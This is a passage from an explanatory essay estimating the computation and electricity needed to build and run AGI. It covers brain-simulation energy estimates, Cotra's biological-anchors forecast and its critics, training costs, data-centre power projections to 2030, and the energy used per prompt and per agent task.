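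Winfield makes a different energy argument, about creating human-level AI by artificial evolution. Simulating and testing one creature with a human-sized nervous system might take 0.1 exajoules. A million such tests, which Winfield calls a very optimistic number, would take 100,000 exajoules, or nearly 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate. The estimate depends on the AI needing about as many neurons as a person, which Winfield admits is "almost certainly not a safe assumption". The estimate could be a good reason not to evolve an AGI this way, but developers of language models don't use artificial evolution.

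### Multiplying by the slowness of the simulation

Stiefel and Coggan multiply by 30,000 because a computer that works much more slowly than a brain is not doing an equivalent job. The physics is sound. By their figures, simulating one second of human brain activity takes 7.8 × 10^13 joules, so a machine that did it in one second would draw 78 terawatts. A slower machine would draw less power but use the same total energy to simulate the same activity.

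The slowdown depends on the program and the computer. The 2025 mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku was about the same size as Blue Brain's and divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments, but it ran only 32 times slower than real time, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire. Models this detailed commonly run thousands of times slower.

Putting 32 into the equation instead of 30,000 would be wrong, though, because Fugaku is a much larger computer than Blue Brain's. Multiplying speed by running time gives a fairer comparison. Blue Brain's 1,460 teraFLOP/s over eight hours comes to 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP for each simulated second. Fugaku's peak of 442 petaFLOP/s over 32 seconds comes to 1.4 × 10^19. The computation fell only about threefold, although the slowdown fell 900-fold. Neither total accounts for how much of its peak speed the computer achieved, so the true difference could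 be larger or smaller.

### Matching eight billion brains

The largest factor in the higher estimate is the world's population. Stiefel and Coggan argue that people achieve what they do in groups, so a superintelligence would have to outdo humanity as a whole. They acknowledge that ten people don't produce ten times the output of one, and say they want only a rough allowance for cooperation. In their preprint, they used 8 million brains, on the assumption that 1% of people mainly plan and coordinate human affairs, and spend 10% of their lives doing it. Replacing that figure with the whole population raised the estimate a thousandfold.

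If AGI means matching one capable person, G and s are both 1. Even for a superintelligence, eight billion brains seems far too many. That figure includes infants and sleeping people, and it counts learning to read billions of times, once per reader. A computer only has to learn something once, and its owners can then copy the result.

A company can already run AI systems in numbers comparable to the preprint's 8 million brains. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) divides the roughly 19 trillion tokens that GPT-5 processed each day by the number of tokens equivalent to a day of human work. The central estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for this processing. At 700 watts each, they would draw 336 megawatts, or about 50 watts per worker. Epoch AI's *Economic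 impact of AI* (2026) estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running leading models at the same time.

The first estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and Epoch AI says explicitly that OpenAI could not replace 7 million employees. Stiefel and Coggan would presumably call these tasks limited domains too. But if AI systems learn to do the remaining tasks with similar power use, a lack of power will not keep them from working in large groups.

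### The equation with a different estimate of the brain

Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to put their own values into the equation. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is a natural alternative. About 15 H100s reach that speed and draw 10.4 kilowatts, 870 times the brain's 12 watts. They run at full speed, so they need no correction for slowness. The table keeps Stiefel and Coggan's factor of three for superiority throughout.

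| Inputs | Inefficiency (f) | Surpassing one person | Surpassing eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.7 × 10^13 | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| With the division corrected | 6.8 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^14 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |
| Corrected, with the thousandfold saving for emulation | 6.8 × 10^9 | 2.4 × 10^11 W | 1.9 × 10^21 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s on H100s | 870 | 31 kW | 2.5 × 10^14 W |

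The single-person result falls by a factor of 30 billion, to roughly the power of a few electric cars charging at home. Without the factor of three, a machine that only matched one person would need 10.4 kilowatts. These figures leave out cooling and assume that the right software already exists, though writing it is the hard part. But there is a lot of room for error. If the brain's work required 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times the estimate used here, matching one person would require about 10 gigawatts, still less than 1% of US generating capacity.

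With this change, the argument holds only for a machine more ambitious than AGI requires. A machine with three times the combined computing power of all human brains would need 250 terawatts even at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, about 15 times the world's energy use in 2010.

### Detailed brain simulation on present chips

The argument is much stronger as a claim about simulating brains. Blue Brain's figures imply that simulating a human brain in real time would take 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s. Scaling up the Fugaku run to 86 billion neurons gives 1.2 × 10^23. At peak speed, the first would take about six billion H100s drawing 4.4 terawatts, and the second about two billion drawing 1.3 terawatts. Both power figures exceed the generating capacity of the United States, even though an H100 does about 18 times as much calculation per joule as the Blue Brain machine. A real system would need more, since simulations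 rarely come near a chip's peak speed. Less detailed models of the whole brain, with simpler neurons, would need far less power, with estimates of 7 to 146 megawatts.

Slower simulations are more feasible. Arkhipov thinks that a detailed model of a macaque's brain, with about 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. If the computing time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, it would run about 19,000 times slower than real time. A computer of the same speed, with enough memory, would take about three days to simulate one second of a human brain's activity. That could be useful for studying a seizure, but it would be too slow for practical reasoning. Arkhipov also warns that fitting a model on a computer doesn't make it complete or accurate. The mouse model lacks plasticity and neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude.

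Stiefel and Coggan limit their conclusion to current computer architectures and do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle. They expect an efficient one to need something like synthetic biology, with large organic molecules doing the computing. However, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the energy efficiency of conventional chips could still rise about 200-fold within the current paradigm. Simulating a human brain in real time at this level of detail would then take 6 to 22 gigawatts, roughly 6 to 21 times the capacity of the largest AI data centre in late 2026.

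## Forecasts of the computation needed to train AGI

Before anyone can run an AGI, a developer has to train it. Several forecasters have estimated how much computation that would take, mostly to predict when AGI will arrive. Their estimates range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP.

### From a compute requirement to a date

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses the same four inputs as most forecasts of this kind: the training compute that AGI would require, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, the price of computation, and the amount a developer will spend on one training run. AGI becomes affordable when the cost of the training run falls to the amount a developer will spend.

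The example below uses round numbers from Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), which explains the best-known forecast. Suppose training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^33 FLOP.

1. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the run would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars.
2. Better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years. After eight halvings, in 2040, it is 3.9 × 10^30 FLOP.
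3. The price of computation also halves every 2.5 years. In 2040 a dollar buys 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and the run costs about $150 billion.
4. The largest budget for a single run is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, reaching about $180 billion in 2040.

The training run becomes affordable just before 2040. If AGI needed ten times as much computation, the date would move back by only about two and a half years, because falling costs and growing budgets together shrink the gap between cost and budget by a factor of 2.5 each year. Errors in the growth rates affect the date more, because they compound.

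### Cotra's biological anchors

The forecast that Alexander describes is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It defines "transformative AI" as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies were running. When she released the report, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

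Cotra estimated the computation needed by identifying possible biological counterparts to training and giving each a weight. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* and assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Biological comparison | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that computes about as fast as a brain | 10^32 | 15 or 20% |
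| Neural network, medium horizon | The same | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same | 10^37 | 15 or 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Epoch AI and Alexander disagree about whether the short horizon has 15% and the long horizon 20%, or the reverse.

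The lifetime anchor starts from Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, which comes to 10^24 FLOP over 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Cotra raised the figure to 10^28, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and partly because a low figure would imply that existing models should already have been close to transformative.

For the neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed that a machine would need ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, and about 10^15 parameters. A scaling law then gave a training requirement of H × 10^30 FLOP, where H is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This takes a second for a slot machine but may take years for a new company. Cotra did not know which horizon transformative work requires,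 so the three anchors cover 1 to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 seconds to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. Alexander gives lower figures of 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, which correspond to the shortest horizon in each range.

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched among compact genomes that build brains, rather than among all possible brains. The human genome would count as about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, each of which takes a long time to test. Alexander objects that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and that most human genes have little to do with intelligence. The evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^20 living animals and 10^5 FLOP/s per animal, treating every animal as a nematode worm, since nematodes vastly outnumber other animals.

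With these weights, the median requirement is near the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Its median date is later than the one in the example because the requirement is higher, and because Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and limited how far algorithms and hardware could improve.

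Alexander changed the weights and several other inputs at once, which moved the median only to about 2065. This made the forecast look less sensitive to its inputs than it was, because some of the changes offset others.

### Cotra's revisions and the error in algorithmic progress

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, moved the median to 2040, and gave a 60% chance by 2050. The main reason was that Cotra no longer thought transformative AI required a model that could do almost everything remote workers do. Automating most AI research now seemed enough, because much faster AI research would soon automate the rest. Cotra also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as Cotra's earlier report had assumed.

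One revision instead raised the estimate of the compute required. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers could get a better model from the same compute by making it smaller and training it on more data. Cotra had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, so the finding implied that a model of that size needed more data, and therefore more compute. Readers objected that a more efficient way to train models can't increase the compute needed for AGI. They were right, because developers could keep using the old method.

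The largest error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had researched least. The forecast relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, expecting slower progress on a broad task that nobody could optimise directly. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), data from Epoch AI instead show algorithms becoming three times as efficient every year. The computation used in the largest training runs also grew 3.6-fold a year. Together, these increases made "effective compute" grow 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra's model had implied 3.6-fold.

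Correcting the 2.5-year halving to a threefold improvement every year moves the result in the example above from 2040 to 2030. Alexander reports a similar shift in Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which originally had a median of 2043 but gave 2030 when John Crox reran it with Epoch AI's numbers. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound apart from one bad input. But 2030 only matches what many forecasters now expect. The compute requirement remains untested because nobody has trained an AGI yet.

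### Whether brains and evolution are any guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects this approach. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the arrival date of AGI depends on the available computing power, on progress in understanding intelligence, and on how much computing power AGI needs at each level of understanding. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they know almost nothing about how much AGI needs. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

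Yudkowsky also expects skilled engineers to need less computation than a brain uses. A chip can carry out a billion sequential steps per second, while a neuron rarely fires more than 200 times per second. A brain therefore has to do many things in parallel that a computer could do in sequence with less computation.

Cotra's defenders reply that the forecast is best read as a soft upper bound, because somebody may have found a cheaper way to build AGI by the time anyone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force. The bound holds only if brute force would succeed, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that enlarging GPT-3's design would lead to something like GPT-4 and not much further.

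Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, though not only by getting larger. Alexander argues that no paradigm shift has been needed. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) counters that test-time compute, which lets a model reason longer before answering, is the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, because it brought large gains without much larger training runs. One reader replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

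Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress supports Yudkowsky more than the dispute over paradigms does. Engineers' knowledge improved much faster than she expected, and this mattered more than the biology. Alexander notes that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast.

### Epoch AI's direct approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses scaling laws rather than biology to set an upper bound on the computation needed. It estimates how much training a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its work from a person's over a whole task.

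Some of a language model's prediction error is unavoidable, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest measures how far the model's text differs from human text. This gap, d, is measured in nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). After reading n tokens written by the model, an ideal judge has on average n × d nats of evidence that a machine wrote them. The judge needs ln 10, or about 2.3, nats to reach odds of 10 to 1. That takes 2.3/d tokens, or 230 tokens if the gap is 0.01. To stay undetected for a 10,000-token paper, the model would need a gap of at most 0.00023.

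The compute required therefore rises steeply with the length of the task. If every tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the gap, roughly as in the Chinchilla scaling law, a task ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute. Real experts are worse judges than the ideal one, which lowers the requirement. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* (2023), which supports this reasoning, gives a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper bound of about 10^40.

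The method assumes, reasonably, that a model can do a long task if its work is indistinguishable from a person's throughout. A model can also do the task without meeting this condition, for example by writing correct software in an obviously inhuman style, so the method gives an upper bound on the computation needed. Reinforcement learning makes the bound looser still, because it doesn't depend on imitation. The method also assumes that scaling laws will continue to hold for models many times larger than any yet trained.

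### Human work at human cost

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set a stricter test. AI must do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of training and any robot body, and it must already be in large-scale use. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities, for steps such as inventing the algorithms, building enough chips and avoiding war, and estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

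The least likely step, at 16%, was cutting the running cost to $25 an hour. They estimated the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need within four orders of magnitude of that. They judged 2023 hardware to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude.

With these inputs, hardware would still fall short by three orders of magnitude, so AGI could meet the price only if it needed at most a thousandth of the brain's computation. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is about 17%, close to the 16%. Replacing Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s raises the chance to 79%. The overall probability would still be only 2%, because the chance is multiplied by nine other factors.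 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, but argue that each step is necessary.

Their view of hardware has held up reasonably well, and it fits Epoch AI's estimate that chips' energy efficiency can improve a further 200-fold, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. Their estimate of the computation looks much too high for the work that AI can already do. Llama 3's largest model performs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s when writing 50 tokens per second, roughly eight million times less than the middle of their range for the brain. Even a thousand copies working on one person's job would use 8,000 times less than that middle value.

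Cost doesn't prevent such work either. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI would cost about 14 cents an hour each. But these systems fall short of doing nearly all human work, and 2043 is far off, so the forecast could still be correct.

### The largest models of 2026

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* repeats estimates of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5. It attributes the estimates to Epoch AI but takes them from a chatbot's summary, so they are weak evidence.

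Two rough calculations suggest how much computation the largest training runs of 2026 might use. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and growth of 3.6-fold a year since then gives 6.5 × 10^26. The largest data centre, at 1,037 megawatts, could power about 740,000 H100s if each needs 1,400 watts, including servers and cooling. Running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, they would perform 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Newer chips could do more with the same power, but a developer would seldom devote the whole site to one run for that long.

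To compare these figures with Cotra's anchors, they must be converted to the computation needed with 2020 algorithms. A threefold efficiency gain every year for six years is a factor of 729, so the two estimates are equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The conversion is uncertain because the efficiency gains may not apply equally to every skill.

Even without the conversion, models had passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 by 2022, when Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24. Neither PaLM nor Llama 3 was an AGI. With the conversion, the largest runs have also passed Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 10^28 and have roughly reached the bottom of the short-horizon range, at 10^30. They remain far below the genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors.

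The models' abilities fit that position fairly well. Alexander cites METR, a research group that measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a person. Early in 2026, systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take several hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. By the end of the year, they often completed software tasks of a day or more. The short-horizon anchor rests on the idea that training on short tasks could be enough for transformative AI. Progress so far is compatible with that idea but doesn't show that the next two or three orders of magnitude of computation will be enough.

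Adding computation alone may also not be enough to reach the higher anchors. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that delays within and between chips would cap training runs at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP on modern GPU systems. If AGI needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, developers will have to make algorithms at least 300 times more efficient or change how they build their clusters. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, they would pass that threshold by 2026.

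### Forecasts since 2025

Some recent forecasts still use effective compute but don't base the requirement on biology. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It uses METR's measurements of task length to estimate how much effective compute such a system requires. This estimate is therefore based on measured model performance, but it requires extrapolating to tasks longer than any that models have completed.

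Others directly extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that this length doubles every 170 days and expects AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, at which point automation might speed up AI research. The length would grow nearly 400-fold over those four years. This forecast needs no estimate of the brain's computation or of AGI's training compute, but it still depends on compute indirectly, because the trend emerged while developers were rapidly expanding training and inference. Redwood Research expects that expansion to slow towards the end of the four years, and is not very confident about extrapolating that far.

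## What frontier AI costs in money and electricity

Forecasts that extend the recent growth in training compute assume that developers can keep paying for chips and finding the electricity to run them. According to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency [IEA], 2026), leading data-centre companies have announced $715 billion in capital spending for 2026. The entire US energy sector invested less than $600 billion in 2024. Chips and the equipment around them make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. Electricity accounts for only about a tenth, but a shortage can keep a finished site from opening.

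### What it costs to train a model

The most thorough public estimate of training costs is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in hardware and energy, although the hardware had cost about $800 million to buy. The owner still has the chips after the run, so the paper counts only the value that the hardware lost during it. It assumes that old chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come onto the market, so using $100 worth of new hardware for 90 days costs about $8. The $40 million is the figure to compare with the model's revenue, but a company needed about $800 million for hardware before it could start the run.

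Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64% of the cost, research staff 29 to 49% (including company shares), and electricity 2 to 6%. These figures leave out data-centre buildings and training data. Cottier and colleagues assumed that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning brought the total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run.

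That range now looks too low. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of the research computing budget at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, so the total budget was more than four times the cost of the final runs. But Epoch AI points out that chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs may account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

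Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, it would pass $1 billion around the start of 2027, though it may already have done so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. The largest data centre in 2026 could power 740,000 H100 chips. Renting that many for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost $3.6 billion, which is a rough ceiling for a run that year, though a typical large run probably costs much less.

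Company budgets are larger still. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and inference. If final training runs took less than a quarter of the research half, they used less than an eighth of the company's computing power. The price of the final run is therefore a poor guide to what a developer must spend to produce a leading model and offer it to the public.

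### Why power can be cheap and still scarce

The IEA gives a capital cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity for the most advanced AI data centres, including their computers. That is five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power plant. A rough calculation shows how little of the total is electricity, assuming $45,000 per kilowatt and equipment that lasts five years:

1. The capital cost comes to $9,000 per kilowatt per year.
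2. One kilowatt of constant use is 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $876 at 10 cents each.
3. Electricity is therefore about 9% of the total.

Cottier and colleagues used a different method and also estimated that electricity makes up an average of 9% of the cost of final training runs. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total cost by only 9%.

Delays cost much more than electricity. On the same assumptions, a one-gigawatt site loses about $25 million in value per day whether it runs or not, while a full day's electricity costs $2.4 million. An owner with finished servers and no grid connection would do better to pay three times the usual price for power than to wait.

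But money can't always buy power quickly. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The IEA reports waits of five to ten years for a grid connection in many places, two to three years for a transformer and about five years for a gas turbine. Some developers generate electricity on site instead. Ostrovsky describes how xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to keep the supply reliable as the load varies. The extra capacity is affordable given the price of the chips, but it worsens the turbine shortage.

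Data centres also strain local grids. They use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but more than 20% of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). In Texas, large customers, mostly data centres, had applied for more than 230 gigawatts of grid connections by January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. The IEA expects developers to build only some of these projects, but nobody knows how many.

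### The scale in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, which ranks it second to the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts. The ranking is uncertain because about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028.

The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates suggests that computation per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 40% a year. The IEA puts the improvement for leading AI chips at 30 to 40% a year over the past decade.

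Epoch AI estimates that companies worldwide have installed AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. It reports that the capacity they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. No single developer has most of these chips. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Those built mainly for AI used 155 terawatt-hours, an average of about 18 gigawatts, and their consumption grew by 50%. S&P Global's widely used estimate for all data centres is higher, at 788 terawatt-hours, but it includes cryptocurrency mining, which Our World in Data estimates uses 150 to 200 terawatt-hours. Without mining, the S&P figure is still a fifth to a third higher than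 the IEA's, so even present consumption is rather uncertain.

### Projections to 2030 and what could hold them back

In its central projection, the IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused data centres would use 465 terawatt-hours of that, triple their 2025 consumption. This implies average growth of 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If growth stayed at 50% a year, AI-focused data centres would use nearly 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2030.

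Ostrovsky expects much higher electricity demand than the IEA does if present trends continue. AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030, close to the average of 120 gigawatts that all of US industry used in 2025. The IEA's 465 terawatt-hours is an average of 53 gigawatts for the whole world. Part of the gap may be the difference between peak demand and average use, but most of it arises because Ostrovsky extends a trend, while the IEA counts the servers that manufacturers expect to ship. The IEA's approach seems safer for the next two years, because the supply of memory chips and electrical equipment already limits what companies can build, but it may well be too cautious for 2030. The IEA itself sees more room for demand to exceed its projections after 2030.

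Memory supply is currently one of the tightest limits on building AI servers. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. A new factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until late 2027. Analysts it cites think memory supply can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until then.

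Power could also limit the size of a single training run. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year and could reach 10 gigawatts by 2030, while the largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7. Developers could get around this by training one model across several data centres connected by fibre-optic cable. They could also switch off some machines when demand on the grid peaks. Ostrovsky cites a calculation that cutting data centres' annual energy use by just 0.25% in this way would free 76 gigawatts of existing capacity. However, a large training run is hard to interrupt, and few operators do this yet.

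The IEA's projection implies investment of $3.9 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. Until recently, the largest companies paid for data centres mostly with cash from their businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would begin to exceed that cash in the third quarter of that year. AI companies had already borrowed about $200 billion in 2025 through bonds and other debt.

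The IEA reports that the market value of large cloud companies and chip designers stopped growing after October 2025, partly because investors worried about how fast spending on data centres was rising. By February 2026, newer data-centre companies such as CoreWeave had lost almost all their gains since March 2025. Shares in chip manufacturers kept rising, helped by the shortage of memory.

Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and they may make lenders more cautious. But they don't take away money that companies have already raised, and the sites due to open in 2027 are mostly under construction, so weak share prices are a warning mainly about projects planned for 2028 and later. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power, though the study covered one unusually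 fast-growing company.

### Energy per prompt and per task

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity in May 2025, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this and the computers that host them used 0.06. Spare machines kept ready for a surge in demand added 0.02, and cooling and other overheads added another 0.02. Counting only the chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

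The measurement covered only text, not images or video, and left out the energy used by model training, the internet connection and the user's own device. To calculate the median, Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. They preferred this to the mean because a few very demanding prompts would dominate a mean. The median fairly describes a typical prompt, but multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would underestimate Gemini's total consumption, perhaps by a lot.

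Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Improvements to the models accounted for a factor of 23, and keeping machines busier accounted for a factor of 1.4. Part of the gain came from small models that Google trained to imitate its larger ones, so the energy needed to run any given model fell less than 33-fold.

Longer and more complicated tasks use much more energy, as the table shows.

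| Use | Energy (Wh) | What the figure includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 | Chips, host computers, spare machines, cooling | Elsworth and colleagues |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, 2026 | 0.6 | Also a share of the energy for developing the model | Ostrovsky |
| Prompt with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 | Estimate for 2025 | Our World in Data |
| Prompt with 75,000 words of input | 40 | Estimate for 2025 | Our World in Data |
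| Agent task without reasoning | 1.1 | GPUs only | IEA |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 7.6 | GPUs only | IEA |
| Agent task with reasoning | 50 | GPUs only | IEA |

A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The IEA's figure comes from an open model with 70 billion parameters. With reasoning switched off, the same model used 0.05 watt-hours, about 150 times less. The agent tasks consist of four to six calls to this model. These figures are rough. The benchmark handles one request at a time, so a busy commercial service would probably use less energy per task. An agent that works on a program for hours makes far more than six calls and could use much more energy.

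Ordinary chat accounts for little of the electricity that AI companies use. The IEA calculates that ten billion queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres consume. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but didn't explain what that included. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day that summer, so answering them would have drawn about 35 megawatts. By the end of the year, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, half of it for inference. Even if it had only half as much capacity in the summer, chat at 0.34 watt-hours per prompt would have needed less than a tenth of the inference share. Either the true average was much higher or most of the capacity served other purposes, such as video, agents and business customers. Some of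 the capacity may also have been unused.

### Comparing a model's energy with a person's

A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 216 gigawatt-hours. A human brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so the run uses as much energy as about 62,000 brains do in that time. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 310 gigawatt-hours, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Our World in Data. That is enough for 88,000 brains over the same twenty years.

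The ratio of training energy to brain energy looks less dramatic after adjusting for what each produces. Twenty years of brain energy produce one educated person, while copies of a trained model can serve a billion people. Spread over a billion users, the 216 gigawatt-hours used in training come to about 0.2 kilowatt-hours each, as much as 900 median Gemini prompts. The brain's 3.5 megawatt-hours also leave out the rest of the upbringing. The European Union uses about 6,200 kilowatt-hours of electricity per inhabitant each year, counting homes, offices and factories, or 124 megawatt-hours over twenty years. By that measure, the training run equals the twenty-year electricity use of about 1,700 people, rather than the brain energy of 62,000. However, if a developer spends less than a quarter of its research computing on the final run, producing the model takes at least four times as much energy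 as that run. Neither total includes the evolution that shaped the brain or the effort of the people who wrote the training text.

For a single task, the result depends even more on what one counts. The IEA's figure of 50 watt-hours for an agent task with reasoning covers only GPUs. Elsworth and colleagues found that total energy use in Google's data centres is 1.72 times chip energy use. At that ratio, the task would use 86 watt-hours. The table shows how long a person could work on the same energy, based on an average diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, which supplies about 100 watts.

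| What counts as the person's energy | Power | Same energy as a 0.24 Wh prompt | Same energy as an 86 Wh agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
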